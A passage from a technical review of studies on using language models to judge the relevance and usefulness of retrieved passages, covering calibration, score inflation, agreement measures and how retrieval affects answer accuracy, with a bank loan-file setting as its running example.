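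Worse calibration is a serious problem for the cost-ratio rule but matters much less for a threshold set from labelled examples, which depends only on the order of the scores. Fine-tuning greatly improved that order, as the AUROC column shows. A bank should still check performance on the grade it cares about, because for the even smaller Ministral 3B, fine-tuning raised macro F1 from 0.520 to 0.611 but lowered F1 for the top usefulness grade from 0.642 to 0.603.

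### An earlier test with better calibration

In 2024, Ni and colleagues, including Schimanski, found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on similar documents. They asked it whether passages from corporate climate reports were helpful for answering a question, which is closer to judging usefulness than relevance. GPT-4 gave a reason, a yes or no, and a confidence from 0 to 1. Two annotators labelled the test passages independently, and an expert in climate disclosure settled their disagreements.

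GPT-4 had an F1 of 0.86 and a combined calibration score of 94, where 100 is perfect and the score is an average of AUROC and the two error measures. By the same formula, GPT-4.1's results in *UsefulBench* come to about 84 for usefulness and 92 for relevance.

The tests differ in ways that favoured GPT-4. Half of the passages in GPT-4's test came from outside the top five search results, and most of those were probably easy to reject, whereas the analysts in *UsefulBench* had picked every passage as potentially relevant. GPT-4's test also used yes/no labels, which avoid the problem with the middle grade. GPT-4 had also drafted the definitions of relevance that the annotators followed, so the labels may reflect its interpretation of the questions.

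GPT-4 did less well without such shared definitions. Ni and colleagues also tested it on passages that analysts had marked while reading whole reports with their own questions in mind. GPT-4 ranked these passages by relevance and scored an nDCG of 0.632 over the top ten places, compared with 0.634 for a large embedding model and 0.528 for random order. As in the later study, the language model was no better than a good embedding model at reproducing working analysts' preferences.

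Fine-tuning also gave better results in the earlier study, where a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B matched GPT-4's calibration score. The training data may explain the difference. The Llama model was trained on GPT-4's replies, which included a confidence for each answer, while the Ministral models were trained on the analysts' grades, which did not express uncertainty.

### The searcher's own opinion

Some datasets record how useful the actual reader found a page, whereas analysts and annotators judge usefulness for an imagined reader. *LLM-Driven Usefulness Judgment for Web Search Evaluation* (Dewan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used two collections of web searches in which people had rated the usefulness of each page they clicked on, on a scale from 0 to 3. The models received each page's title and search summary, along with records of the person's behaviour, such as time spent on the page and satisfaction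 with the search.

Llama 3.3 70B with a detailed scoring guide had the highest rank correlation with the searchers' grades, at 0.48. Fine-tuning did not help the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Its accuracy on a simplified yes/no version of the task fell from 81% to 80% on one collection and from 59% to 58% on the other.

Dewan and colleagues also split one collection into four groups, according to whether outside assessors had rated a page's relevance high or low and whether the searcher had found it useful. Correlations were weak in all four, partly because grades vary less within a group. The highest correlation in each group was 0.30 for relevant pages that the searchers did not find useful, 0.21 for pages that were both relevant and useful, and 0.19 for each of the two groups with low relevance. The scoring guide, which gave the best overall result, lowered all five models' correlations for useful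 pages with low relevance, four of them to zero or slightly below. This is a drawback for a filter, which is likely to lose pages that are useful despite looking irrelevant.

### Audit rules in Brazil

Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts audits public spending and publishes thousands of rules for its staff and for other public bodies. In *NORMASTCU*, Fernandes, Castro and colleagues (2026) had four of the court's auditors grade documents from this collection for 46 common user queries. The top grade of 2 went to documents that answer the query directly and sufficiently, so the scale measures something close to usefulness. Three models then graded the same 812 query-document pairs: DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini and Sabiazinho-4, which a Brazilian company trained for Portuguese.

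All three models graded higher than the auditors on average, as language-model judges also tend to do on web-search data. On the scale from 0 to 2, DeepSeek's mean grade was 0.08 points above the auditors' and Sabiazinho's was 0.52 above, the smallest and largest gaps. Asking the models for a short reason before the grade made little difference.

A judge can be too generous on average and still miss important documents. Both errors appear in the pairs on which the auditors were unanimous. All four auditors gave 360 pairs a grade of 0. DeepSeek agreed on about three-quarters of these, but GPT-5 mini graded nearly half of them 1 or 2, so a threshold of 1 would let those documents through. All four auditors gave another 66 pairs a grade of 2. The judges graded 14% to 29% of these lower, depending on the model and the prompt, so a threshold of 2 would drop documents that the auditors considered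 fully relevant.

The study also measured agreement with weighted Cohen's kappa, which gives partial credit when two grades are close. Kappa was 0.55 to 0.73 between pairs of auditors, but only 0.32 to 0.53 between a model and an auditor. The models agreed with each other more closely than with the auditors, at 0.63 to 0.91, which is another reason not to rely on one model to check another.

Some of the disagreement may come from differences in what the auditors and the models read. The auditors saw a title and summary and could open the full document, while the models received only the text. The auditors also helped maintain the collection, so they knew which rules mattered in practice.

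Despite these differences, Fernandes and colleagues were able to use the models' grades to rank 15 search systems. The ranking was usually close to the one based on the auditors' grades when the measure rewarded good documents near the top of the list, but the match was less reliable for precision and recall. A team could therefore use a model judge to choose between search engines, but would still need people's labels to estimate how much its filter misses.

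### Which measure of agreement to use

Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, argue that Cohen's kappa can understate how well a judge agrees with people. They work at Bloomberg, whose legal research service uses language models to find and summarise documents. They compared six judges' grades for the relevance of retrieved passages, from 1 to 4, with those of human raters. The best judge, GPT-4o, matched the raters' grade exactly 56% of the time. Its kappa was 0.35, but its score on Gwet's AC2, another measure of agreement, was 0.78.

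Both measures use the formula given earlier for kappa, but they estimate chance agreement differently. Suppose a judge and an assessor each call 5 of 100 passages useful, with only two in common. They agree on 94 passages. Under kappa, the expected chance agreement between two raters who each reject 95% of passages is 90.5%. Their actual agreement is 3.5 points above that, out of a possible 9.5, so kappa is only 0.37.

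Gwet's measure assumes that chance agreement becomes rarer as the labels become more lopsided. With two labels, it estimates chance agreement as

2 × p × (1 − p),

where p is the average share of passages that the two raters call useful. Here that is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, and AC2 is 0.93. Pradhan and colleagues recommend AC2 for skewed labels because kappa can be close to zero even when two raters agree on nearly everything. Their appendix, however, describes a version of this quantity as chance disagreement, when in Gwet's formula it determines chance agreement.

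The high AC2 is misleading for a passage filter, because the judge in this example missed three of the five useful passages. A judge that dropped all 100 passages would score even higher on AC2, at 0.95, while its kappa would be 0. AC2 suits a team that wants to know how often two raters give the same label, but a team worried about missed evidence should report recall. Kappa is also a better indicator of missed evidence than AC2.

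Skewed labels also explain only part of the gap between GPT-4o's Cohen's kappa of 0.35 and its AC2 of 0.78. Basic kappa treats a 3 and a 4 as a complete disagreement, whereas AC2 gives partial credit for near misses. GPT-4o scored 0.70 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is sensitive to skew but can also give partial credit, so most of the gap seems to come from the partial credit.

### Documents that are out of date

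A passage can be relevant and specific but out of date, such as a clause in a loan file that a later amendment replaced. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether judges notice when a passage has been replaced. The main test used internet standards instead of contracts because the publisher of the standards records exactly which document replaced which, so the labels didn't depend on anyone's opinion.

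Each judge reviewed answers that cited a replaced standard. The prompt included the titles, dates and summaries of the old and new documents, without any sentence that mentioned the replacement. In some runs, it also included a line from a record of amendments. The researchers had deleted half the entries from this record, so it wrongly listed 24 of the 48 replaced standards as still in force. The table shows how many of these 24 errors each judge caught.

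| Judge | No record | Incomplete record | Incomplete record with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

All four judges did worse with the incomplete record than with no record, and they usually passed the outdated answer without comment. Changing "in force" to the accurate "no replacement recorded" didn't get the judges to catch these answers again. Warning them that the record was incomplete helped three of the judges, but those three also went back to flagging some older standards that were still valid. Deleting a different random set of entries caused a similar drop.

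A judge that scores one passage at a time is at a disadvantage compared with these judges, because it usually has no newer document for comparison. A bank could add each document's status to the prompt, but any gaps in the bank's records would then probably carry over into the judge's scores. When the record was complete, the judges caught nearly every error, but a simple lookup without a language model would have done the same.

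### Right for the wrong reason

Shah and colleagues counted an error as caught only if the judge gave the right reason, namely that a later document had replaced the one cited. In an earlier pilot, Gemini was given only the citation, not the documents. It objected to all 24 outdated answers but gave the right reason for 11. With both documents in the prompt, the stronger models gave the right reason almost every time they objected.

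The pilot also tested Qwen 2.5 32B, an older open model, as a judge. It caught 42 of 48 outdated citations, but it also objected to 43 of 48 correct answers that cited the same documents at a date when they were still valid. It was objecting to old documents in general, which the researchers could not have learned from its catch rate alone.

The gap between objecting and giving the right reason was larger in a side study that used actual clauses, from Indian rules on rooftop solar power. Seven judges reviewed 42 decisions that cited a replaced clause. Claude Opus 4.5 objected to all 42 and gave the right reason for 34, while Qwen 2.5 32B objected to 35 and gave the right reason for only four. The gap ranged from 19 to 74 percentage points across the judges. Shah and colleagues treat these figures as descriptive only, because their answer key failed its quality checks. Human reviewers reached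 a different outcome from the key on 18 of 60 candidate cases, and the researchers dropped those 18.

*LLMs as Assessors* (Saha, Mitra and Dutta, 2026) tested models' reasons for judging Wikipedia articles relevant by asking them to highlight the relevant parts. Human assessors had already done the same for 120 queries in 2009 and 2010. The study used three small models, so its results may not hold for current ones.

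Llama 3.1 8B recognised at least 90% of the relevant articles, but it also accepted about 70% of the irrelevant articles that ranked highly in search results. Its highlighting was similarly indiscriminate. In the 2009 collection, it marked more than half of the article in 81% of cases. Marking more text automatically raises recall because less of the relevant text is left out.

GPT-4.1 mini was more selective. In its most precise run on the 2009 collection, 62% of the text it highlighted matched the assessors' highlights, and it found 72% of what they had marked. It did worse when the relevant text was scattered. The paper also shows that Llama's precision was lower when only a small part of a long article was relevant.

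When asked for a yes or no on whole articles, GPT-4.1 mini rejected 39% of the relevant ones in the 2009 collection. An article counted as relevant if the assessors had highlighted even one sentence of it, and a model may reasonably reject an article that is mostly about something else. This is a good reason to score short passages instead of whole documents. An analyst could also easily check a working filter by having the model quote the words that make each passage useful, then comparing a sample of those quotes with the words they would have chosen.

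### When the experts disagree

All the tests that use people's labels treat those labels as correct, but experts often disagree, as the legal reviewers in the Redgrave study did. The four Brazilian auditors all agreed on only 54% of the pairs. On 18%, at least one auditor gave a 0 and another a 2.

Many of these disagreements arose because the query didn't specify what the user wanted. One query was "rules of procedure". The court has such rules, its training institute has its own, and later acts have amended both. One auditor could reasonably accept all of these documents, and another only the court's main rules.

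Averaging the grades hides disagreement between auditors. If two auditors give a 0 and two give a 2, the reference label is 1, a grade that nobody chose. A judge that gives a 2 is off by one point, even though half the auditors agree with it. Its distance from the average doesn't show which reading of the query was right.

What recall measures also depends on how the labels are combined. Averaging the labels gives 154 pairs the top grade of 2, but at least one auditor gave a 2 to 306 pairs. A judge could find all 154 and still miss many of the other 152. If missing a document is much worse than a false alarm, a bank could count a document as useful when any of its experts does, and accept the extra reading.

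The three sustainability analysts agreed on their labels in a meeting, so the final labels don't show how much they disagreed beforehand. Schimanski and colleagues don't report how often the analysts gave the same grade before they met. Without that figure, we can't tell whether GPT-4.1's macro F1 of 0.659 is far below what a fourth analyst would achieve or close to it.

Ni and colleagues marked a passage as uncertain if their annotators strongly disagreed about it or mostly considered it partly relevant. They checked whether GPT-4 was less confident about these passages. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the score was 0.39 when the prompt didn't define relevance and 0.54 when it did. Low confidence therefore helps somewhat in finding passages that experts would dispute, but a bank that sent only low-confidence passages to a second analyst would still miss many disputed ones.

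## Whether a high score means a better answer

Analysts' labels show whether a judge agrees with people about which passages are useful. When a model writes the answer, researchers can also measure a passage's usefulness by how it affects the answer.

### Accuracy with and without the passage

Under this second definition,

usefulness = accuracy with the passage − accuracy without it.

For a single question, the answer is either right (1) or wrong (0), so usefulness is 1, 0 or −1.

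One test question is "When did the right to buy scheme start?", which refers to the British policy that lets public-housing tenants buy their homes. The correct answer is 1980, and one passage names the Housing Act 1980 as the law that introduced the policy. If a model is wrong without this passage and right with it, the passage has a usefulness of 1 − 0 = 1. If the model is already right without the passage and stays right with it, the passage has a usefulness of 1 − 1 = 0. Another passage discusses the policy's place in the Conservative Party's 1974 manifesto. If a model answers 1980 without this passage and 1974 with it, the passage has a usefulness of 0 − 1 = −1.

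The question comes from a test in *Are Large Language Models Good at Utility Judgments?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). GPT-3.5 Turbo selected three passages by relevance: the correct one, the one about the manifesto, and a copy of the correct one with "1980" replaced by "Gibraltar". Given all three, it answered 1979, the year Margaret Thatcher took office. It answered 1980 when given only the correct passage.

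Comparing a model's answers with and without a passage can overstate the passage's usefulness. *Evaluating Compressed Memory* (2026) tested xRAG-7B, a small model that reads passages in compressed form, on 11,313 trivia questions. Its answers had a word-overlap F1 of 19.4 without a passage and 29.9 with the retrieved one. A passage taken from a different question raised F1 to 24.8, so about half of the gain did not require the right passage. A careful test therefore also compares each passage with an unrelated one.

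### Different models, different useful passages

In *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the definition to four open models. They gave each model one passage at a time and counted the passage as useful only if it turned a wrong answer into a right one. The table shows how accurately three of the models answered questions that people had typed into Google.

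| Passages given to the model | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 25% | 35% |
| Top 20 search results | 58% | 58% | 64% |
| Chosen by people | 70% | 67% | 74% |
| Search results useful to that model | 76% | 75% | 78% |

The last row shows an upper limit that a working system is unlikely to reach, because the researchers used the answer key to find those passages. Passages chosen by people did much better than the full list of search results, but on two of the three question sets, only about half of them counted as useful to any given model. Some of the others did not help because the model could already answer the question, and some because it failed to use the passage. The useful ones tended to be written in language more predictable to the model.

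Each model did best with its own useful passages, second best with those chosen by people, and worst with those useful to another model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that useful passages don't transfer between models, but this result follows partly from how they define a useful passage. A model has no useful passages for a question it can answer unaided, so a second model given the first model's passages gets no help with that question. The differences would probably be smaller for a private loan file, where no model knows the answers in advance.

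The models were poor at identifying passages that would help them. The prompt asked for passages that were both useful and new to the model. Even with the best method for each model, F1 was only 50 to 54 across six question sets. When no passage was useful, they still tended to select some.

The models' selections had little effect on accuracy. When Llama 3.1 8B chose from the whole list at once, its accuracy rose from 58.6% with all 20 passages to 59.5%. When it judged passages one at a time, as a threshold filter does, its accuracy fell to 57.5%. Qwen3 8B's accuracy was 59.9% with all 20 passages, 61.4% when it chose from the list, and 57.4% when it judged passages one at a time.

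### Passages that make answers worse

Search results can cost a model answers it already had. In the same study, Llama 3.1 8B lost about 15% of its correct answers to the Google questions when it received the top 20 results. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) found a much larger loss. A model with 7 billion parameters knew the answers to 18.5% of the questions, and its accuracy on these fell by 51.2 percentage points when it received search results. On the other 81.5%, its accuracy rose by 8 points. The net effect was

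0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 = −3.0 points.

That study accepted only answers that matched the key exactly, so some of the loss may be a change in wording.

*Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* scores passages on a continuous scale from −1 (most harmful) to 1 (most helpful). The researchers tell a model to decline if a passage doesn't contain enough information, then measure the probability that it answers anyway. The score is this probability, with a minus sign if the passage doesn't contain the answer. A passage that contains the answer scores 0.9 if the model would answer 90% of the time, and a misleading passage scores −0.8 if the model would answer 80% of the time. An unrelated passage scores close to 0 if the model would almost always decline.

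The researchers gave six models one correct passage and four others without the answer. Accuracy was 5 to 9 percentage points lower when the four were strongly distracting (below −0.8) than when they were weakly distracting (above −0.2). The accuracy of the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, fell from 90% to 84%, slightly more than that of the 3B model, so size alone did not prevent the drop. Both sets of passages score the same on older ranking measures.

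The study's new measure, UDCG, averages the positive scores over all the passages and subtracts a third of the average penalty. It then rescales the result to between 0 and 1, which doesn't change how sets of passages rank. Suppose a set of five passages has one score of 0.9, two of −0.8 and two of 0. Before rescaling, the result is 0.9/5 − (1.6/5)/3, or about 0.07. Replacing the two misleading passages with harmless ones that score 0 raises it to 0.18.

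The researchers then drew ten random sets of five passages for each question. They checked how well each measure's ranking of the sets matched the outcomes, with correct answers first, refusals second and wrong answers last. Averaged over six models and five question sets, the rank correlations were:

| Measure | Correlation with outcomes |
|---|---|
| nDCG | 0.54 |
| Position of the first relevant passage (MRR) | 0.54 |
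| Share of passages that are relevant (precision) | 0.58 |
| UDCG | 0.64 |

The improvement over nDCG is 18%, although the paper reports an average of 36%. The penalty accounts for only part of the improvement. On the Google questions, precision had a correlation of 0.55. Replacing yes/no relevance with the positive scores raised the correlation to 0.58, and adding the penalty raised it to 0.61.

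The penalty does more to prevent wrong answers than to add correct ones. When the researchers picked the best five passages by this score instead of by relevance, the share of correct answers rose by only 1 or 2 percentage points. But the share of wrong answers fell by 40% to 68%, depending on the model, because the models declined to answer more often. In high-stakes work, that may matter more than a few extra correct answers. The scores depended on labels from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had seen the correct answers, so a live system would do worse.

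A later test did not reproduce UDCG's advantage over older measures. Saleminezhad, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Utility Estimation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested UDCG on three small models and found an average correlation of 0.40 with correct answers, against 0.41 for MRR. The findings may differ because this test compared results across different questions, while the earlier one compared different passages for the same question.

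The researchers' own measure reached a correlation of 0.61. It has the model reason step by step over all the passages and cite those it uses. A cited passage gets credit unless the model declines to answer. This makes some of the correlation almost automatic, since a refusal lowers the score and presumably also counts as a failure to answer correctly. The measure also can't filter passages, because the model has to read them all first. When the researchers asked the models to score how much they had relied on each passage, the correlation was only 0.44.

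### Drafting an answer first

The 2024 study introduced prompting a model to judge usefulness instead of relevance. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose from ten passages, which included the correct one, related passages without the answer, and false ones. On the Google questions, asking about usefulness raised precision from 37% to 57%, while recall stayed at about 73%. Hengran Zhang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences is the first author of this study, the study of model-specific usefulness, and three others below, so much of the evidence comes from one group.

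The wording may not explain all of the improvement, because only the usefulness prompt included an instruction to answer the question before choosing. Zhang and colleagues found separately that answering first improves the choice.

The gain also disappeared on a second set of questions, from Microsoft's Bing search engine, where precision rose only from 33% to 37% and recall fell from 85% to 64%. The false passages for the Google questions were real passages with a name or date swapped, which often left them incoherent. For the Bing questions, a language model had written fluent false evidence. A judge that rejects incoherent text may therefore seem better at detecting false claims than it is.

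On the Google questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo kept 93% of the correct passages when it judged them one at a time, compared with 73% when it chose from the list. Judging one at a time was therefore better for someone worried about missed evidence, but the model also kept more passages overall, about four in ten instead of one or two.

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *An Iterative Utility Judgment Framework Inspired by Philosophical Relevance via LLMs*, turned the draft answer into a loop:

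1. The model drafts an answer from all the candidate passages.
2. It selects the passages that are useful for producing that answer.
3. It drafts a new answer from the selected passages and judges all the candidates again.
4. It stops when the selection no longer changes, or after three rounds.

These are the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Google questions:

| Passages used | F1 of the selection | Exactly correct answers |
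|---|---|---|
| All ten candidates | – | 46.5% |
| Selected without a draft | 59 | 48.5% |
| Draft and selection in one reply | 66 | 47.7% |
| Up to three rounds | 74 | 49.7% |
| Passage chosen by people | – | 66.4% |

The loop improved the selection by 14 points but the answers by only about one point. The two columns use different candidates, which explains some of the gap. For the F1 column, the researchers made sure the correct passage was among the ten candidates, but for the answers they used ordinary search results, which sometimes lacked it.

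Drafting helped most when the judge scored passages one at a time. A single round raised F1 from 35 to 55, probably because the draft gave the judge some information from the other passages. Drafting also took less time than long reasoning. Qwen3 8B reached an F1 of 56 in seven seconds per question with a three-round drafting loop that also reranked the passages, compared with 31 seconds when it reasoned at length.

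Using a draft answer is risky in high-stakes work because the judge rates passages by whether they help produce that answer. If the draft wrongly concludes that a borrower has no guarantees, the judge may rate the footnote that disproves it as useless. A team could reduce this risk by drafting two opposing answers and keeping any passage that supports either one.

### Training on a judge's labels

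A judge's labels can also be used to train the search engine that finds the candidate passages. *Utility-Focused LLM Annotation for Retrieval and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used Qwen 2.5 32B to label passages for Bing queries, then trained search models on those labels. On new kinds of documents, these models did better than models trained on human labels, but they did worse on the kind they were trained on. There, training on the judge's labels plus 20% of the human labels matched training on all the human labels.

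This is encouraging for a bank with few labels, although the judge's mistakes would then affect the search. An earlier version of the paper compares the judge's choices with the passages that people had marked. Selecting by relevance kept 93% of the marked passages, and then selecting by usefulness reduced this to 85%. A search engine trained on the judge's labels may learn to rank the missing kinds of passage lower.

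Another approach is to train a small model to do the judging. *Distilling a Small Utility-Based Passage Selector to Enhance Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model with 1.7 billion parameters on Qwen3 32B's choices for 100,000 queries. The small model reads 20 passages at a time, drafts an answer, selects the useful passages and carries up to ten of them into the next batch. There is no threshold to set because the model determines how many passages to keep.

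On simple questions, the selector did about as well as a ranking model of the same size with the best fixed cutoff. It did better on questions that require facts from several documents, and took less than a third of the time:

| Method | Recall | Precision | Exactly correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five from the ranking model | 73% | 29% | 38.4% |
| Selector | 64% | 58% | 41.6% |

The answers improved even though the selector dropped more of the evidence. The selector would therefore suit a team that tuned its filter for answer accuracy, but not one that needed every relevant footnote. The second team also couldn't make the selector keep more, because it has no threshold to lower.

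### When scoring helps most

*A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Lee, Eo and colleagues, 2026) compared the first five search results with the five that a judge scored highest on a scale from 0 to 5. To isolate the effect of scoring, it held the candidate passages, the answering model and the number of passages constant. The prompt asked about relevance, but its top grade was for passages that directly answer the question, which is close to usefulness.

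Across five open models, scoring raised accuracy by an average of 3.3 percentage points on questions with conflicting web sources, 2.7 on Google questions, and only 1.0 on questions about people or things that share a name. Results varied by model. On the conflicting sources, Llama 3.1 70B improved from 69.6% to 76.4%, while Mistral 7B fell from 65.8% to 63.7%, or five fewer correct answers out of 237.

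The gain depended mainly on how many passages the answering model could receive. When it could receive only three, scoring improved accuracy on the conflicting sources by 7.6 points for Mistral and 11.4 for Llama. When it could receive ten, nearly all the candidates fitted, so scoring could change little except their order, and the gains fell to 1.3 and 2.1 points. This is consistent with the test of conformal thresholds, where removing nearly half the text barely changed the answers. If a bank's model can read every candidate, a filter may not improve its accuracy much, though it can still save an analyst's time.

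### Decisions without an answer key

Nearly all of these tests use short factual questions, because the researchers need a known answer to measure accuracy. Some questions about a loan file are also factual, such as whether the borrower had guaranteed a subsidiary's debts. A bank could ask a model these questions about closed files and compare its answers with and without each passage. But the question of whether to make the loan has no known correct answer. Even the outcome doesn't provide one, since a borrower can repay a loan that the bank should have refused.

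Measuring usefulness by the answer also undervalues contrary evidence. Suppose an annual report denies that the company has given any guarantees, and a later filing discloses one. If the question is whether a guarantee exists, the denial is a distracting passage and gets a negative score. A credit analyst would still want to see the denial, because a borrower that misreports its guarantees is a greater risk. A lawyer likewise needs the documents that hurt the client's case as well as those that help it. Saleminezhad and colleagues leave contradictory evidence to future work.

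A footnote that adds nothing to the model's answer can still be essential to the analyst, who has to cite it and check that it is current.

A bank could set a high score threshold for passages sent to the model that drafts the answer, to keep out distracting ones, and a lower threshold for passages shown to the analyst. The analyst could then see contrary and duplicate evidence, and check the draft against passages the model never received.

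## Experiments on inflated scores and overconfidence

A threshold of 1 lets nearly every passage through if the judge gives a 1 to passages that an analyst would give a 0. Researchers have compared judges' scores with people's grades to measure this inflation, and tested whether a judge's confidence shows which of its scores are wrong. Most of these experiments concern relevance or the quality of chatbot answers, and many used small models.

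### Grades above the assessors'

*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on passages from two collections of web searches, dated 2019 and 2020, from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. Assessors had graded the passages from 0 (not relevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant), and the models used the same scale. The table shows how often each model's grade was higher or lower than the assessors'.

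| Model | Too high, 2019 | Too low, 2019 | Too high, 2020 | Too low, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50% | 12% | 51% | 8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62% | 8% | 67% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | 54% | 10% | 55% | 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 47% | 10% | 45% | 7% |

On average, the models graded passages between 0.46 and 0.90 of a point too high. Some of this inflation would appear even if the models made mistakes at random. The published figures imply that assessors gave about 73% of the 2019 passages and 85% of the 2020 passages a 0 or a 1, which leaves more room to grade too high than too low. A judge that picked grades at random would overrate three-quarters of the passages graded 0 and couldn't underrate any of them.

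The models usually gave irrelevant passages a score of 1 or 2, and rarely a 3. A threshold of 1 would therefore keep many irrelevant passages, and raising it to 3 would remove most of them.

Inflated scores do harm when useful and useless passages get the same grade, because no threshold can then separate them. If a judge graded every passage exactly one point too high, a team could correct the error by raising the threshold by one.

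A model that inflates scores can still miss relevant passages, as the Brazilian audit study also found. The models also answered a yes/no question about each passage. A passage counted as relevant if the assessors had graded it 2 or 3. On the 2019 collection, the published figures imply that Llama accepted 26% of the irrelevant passages but rejected 41% of the relevant ones. Gemma accepted 52% of the irrelevant passages and rejected 14% of the relevant ones.

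When Yu and colleagues counted grades of 2 and 3 on the four-point scale as a yes, the models overrated fewer passages than when they answered the yes/no question directly. The four-point scale with a threshold of 2 was therefore better for limiting false alarms. The researchers conclude that models may be better suited to yes/no judgments, since they overrated fewer passages that way (19% to 45%) than when they used all four grades. But that comparison favors yes/no judgments, because a judge has more ways to be wrong with four grades than with two.

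Other models are too strict. In the Wikipedia test by Saha and colleagues, GPT-4o mini rejected 43% of the relevant articles in the 2009 collection, while accepting only 19% of the irrelevant ones that ranked highly in search results. A bank therefore has to measure its own judge's bias before correcting for it.

### Confidence in right and wrong verdicts

A filter could send uncertain cases to a person if the judge were less confident when it was wrong. Yu and colleagues checked this using the probability that each model gave to the grade it wrote. These are the averages for the 2019 collection:

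| Model | Rightly accepted | Wrongly accepted | Rightly rejected | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.902 | 0.881 | 0.958 | 0.914 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.987 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.977 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.939 | 0.932 | 0.951 | 0.904 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.977 | 0.976 | 0.991 | 0.986 |

Qwen's confidence was nearly identical for false alarms and correct acceptances, and Gemma's was slightly higher for false alarms. Confidence was somewhat lower when Llama and Mistral wrongly rejected a passage, but their averages were still above 0.9.

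The averages limit how many errors a confidence cutoff could catch, though they don't give the exact number. If an analyst rechecked every rejection in which Qwen's confidence was below 0.9, they would recover at most 14% of the relevant passages it had rejected. Qwen's average confidence on those passages was 0.986, and a larger share below 0.9 would have made it lower. By the same reasoning, discarding acceptances below 0.9 would remove at most 24% of its false alarms.

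Asking small models to state their confidence does little to identify their errors. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

### Choosing between two passages

Yu and colleagues also had the models choose the more relevant of two passages with different human grades. Each model saw every pair in both orders, and the choice changed with the order in 24% to 45% of pairs. The 24% is probably a misprint for 30%, because the outcomes in its table row add up to only 94%.

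When a model chose the same passage both times, it was right in 85% to 93% of cases. A team could therefore trust a stable choice more than a single one, but it would need two calls per pair and would still have no answer for at least about a third of the pairs. Confidence was again a poor guide, since in around 75% of the pairs where the model reversed its choice, it gave both choices a probability above 0.95.

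The pointwise grades are better evidence of inflation than the reversals. The researchers count a reversal as overrating, reasoning that the model considers the worse passage as good as the better one. But a model that always picked the first passage would also reverse every choice, without rating either passage too highly.

### Length and query words

To find out what affects the grades, Yu and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite passages in four ways: shorter, longer, in the active voice and in the passive voice. They kept only the rewrites that Gemini labelled as preserving the meaning.

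Active-voice and passive-voice versions of the passages had nearly the same effect on grades. Shorter versions got lower grades from all four models. Longer versions raised grades that had started low and sometimes lowered grades that had started high. This is weak evidence of a length effect, because grades at either end of the 0–3 scale can only move toward the middle. The result for shorter versions is clearer, although a summary can lose the detail that answers the query, and only a language model checked for this.

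The researchers then took passages that both the assessors and the models had called irrelevant, and added one sentence at the start. For the query "do goldfish grow", they tried three sentences:

- The answer without the query's words. This sentence explained that "these orange cyprinids" keep getting bigger throughout their lives.
- The query's words without an answer. This sentence presented "goldfish" and "grow" as an example of word grouping.
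- The query itself.

With the answer added, most models scored the passage 1 or 2, and rarely 3. A 2 may be fair, since the rest of the passage was still irrelevant. But a filter with a threshold of 3 would drop nearly all of these passages, even though each one answers the query.

Adding only the query's words to irrelevant passages raised some of their grades. Gemma graded these passages about as high as those that contained an answer, while Qwen still gave most of them a 0. Adding the full query had the largest effect. Gemma then gave most of the irrelevant passages a 3, while Mistral and Qwen were less affected.

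Saha and colleagues found a weaker link between scores and query words in unaltered text. Among irrelevant articles that ranked highly in search results, Llama 3.1 8B's scores had a rank correlation of 0.26 to 0.28 with a standard keyword score. The two findings are compatible because highly ranked articles probably all share words with the query, which leaves less variation to detect, and few real articles open with the exact query.

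Company reports have something similar in their boilerplate. A page headed "Financial guarantees" may explain how the company accounts for guarantees without mentioning whether it has given any. The useful passage may be a short footnote stating that the company "has undertaken to meet the obligations of its subsidiary". If the results carry over, a small judge would tend to grade the boilerplate too high and the footnote too low. Attaching the section heading to each passage, as OCBC's system does, might raise the footnote's grade, but it would also add the query's words to every useless passage in the section.

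These experiments did not test company reports, but a bank could easily do so by adding query words to passages its analysts had rejected and checking whether the scores rise.

Yu and colleagues used only one basic prompt, and their passages were short. The models' training data may also have included the assessors' grades, which would make the models look more accurate than they are.

### Asking for a probability

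A team can measure a judge's confidence from its token probabilities or by asking it directly for the probability that its verdict is right. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compared the two methods on 490 pairs of chatbot answers. The table groups the pairs by the judge's probability that answer A was better, and shows how often A actually was.

| Range | Token probability: average | A was better | Asked-for probability: average | A was better |
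|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.03 | 31% | 0.17 | 12% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.31 | 57% | 0.29 | 41% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.50 | 38% | 0.43 | 53% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.69 | 36% | 0.69 | 46% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.98 | 61% | 0.88 | 76% |

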